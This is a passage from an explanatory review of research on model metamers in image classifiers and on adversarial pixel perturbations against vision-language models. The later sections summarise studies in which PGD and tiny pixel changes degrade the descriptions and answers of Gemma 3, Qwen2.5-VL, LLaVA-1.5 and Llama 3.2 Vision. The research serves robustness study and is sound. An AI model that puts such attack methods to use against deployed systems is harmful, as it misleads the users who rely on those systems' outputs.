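An unrecognisable metamer shows that a network treats two pictures as the same when people do not. The network's class regions therefore differ from human ones, but the network can still have learned something about the class. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested labelled most new photographs correctly, so it must have learned a good deal about telling cats from trucks, yet it also labels countless patterns of static "cat". This is possible because photographs occupy a tiny part of the input space and standard training does little to constrain how the network labels the rest.

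Other search methods also find more recognisable images in standard networks. Feather and colleagues found that how well other networks recognised a metamer was a good predictor of how well people did, which suggests that much of the problem comes from quirks of the individual network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) builds on this idea by matching the activations of several networks at once. Late-layer metamers of a single network remained unrecognisable, but those made for a group of networks could look natural. Menn and colleagues' averaged perturbations had a similar effect.

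*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) instead searches without gradients for pictures that are far from the original but produce similar activations. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these pictures much more often than they recognised metamers. The result is only suggestive because the pictures weren't tested on people. Still, a set of inputs with the same activations can contain both images that look like static and images of recognisable objects, and the search method affects which ones a researcher finds.

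### Models that describe pictures

Small perturbations also affect vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, tested three open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. They asked each model what a picture showed, using 100 ImageNet photographs per setting. Changing each pixel value by 0.002 to 0.005, or roughly 0.5 to 1.3 brightness levels out of 255, could make the descriptions much less like those of the clean pictures. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-VL.

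An open-ended description has no fixed list of classes, so it has no single decision boundary. The researchers measured how much the wording and meaning of the answer changed. This resembles testing whether a classifier's prediction changes, although a changed description may still fit the picture.

Testing a model on questions with known answers comes closer to showing when it is wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to alter pictures, then asked the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision questions about them. Both models became less accurate. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on clean pictures, but its accuracy fell less under attack, especially with larger perturbations. These are fairly small models with public weights, and the attacks relied on access to those weights, so the results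 may not carry over to the largest current systems.
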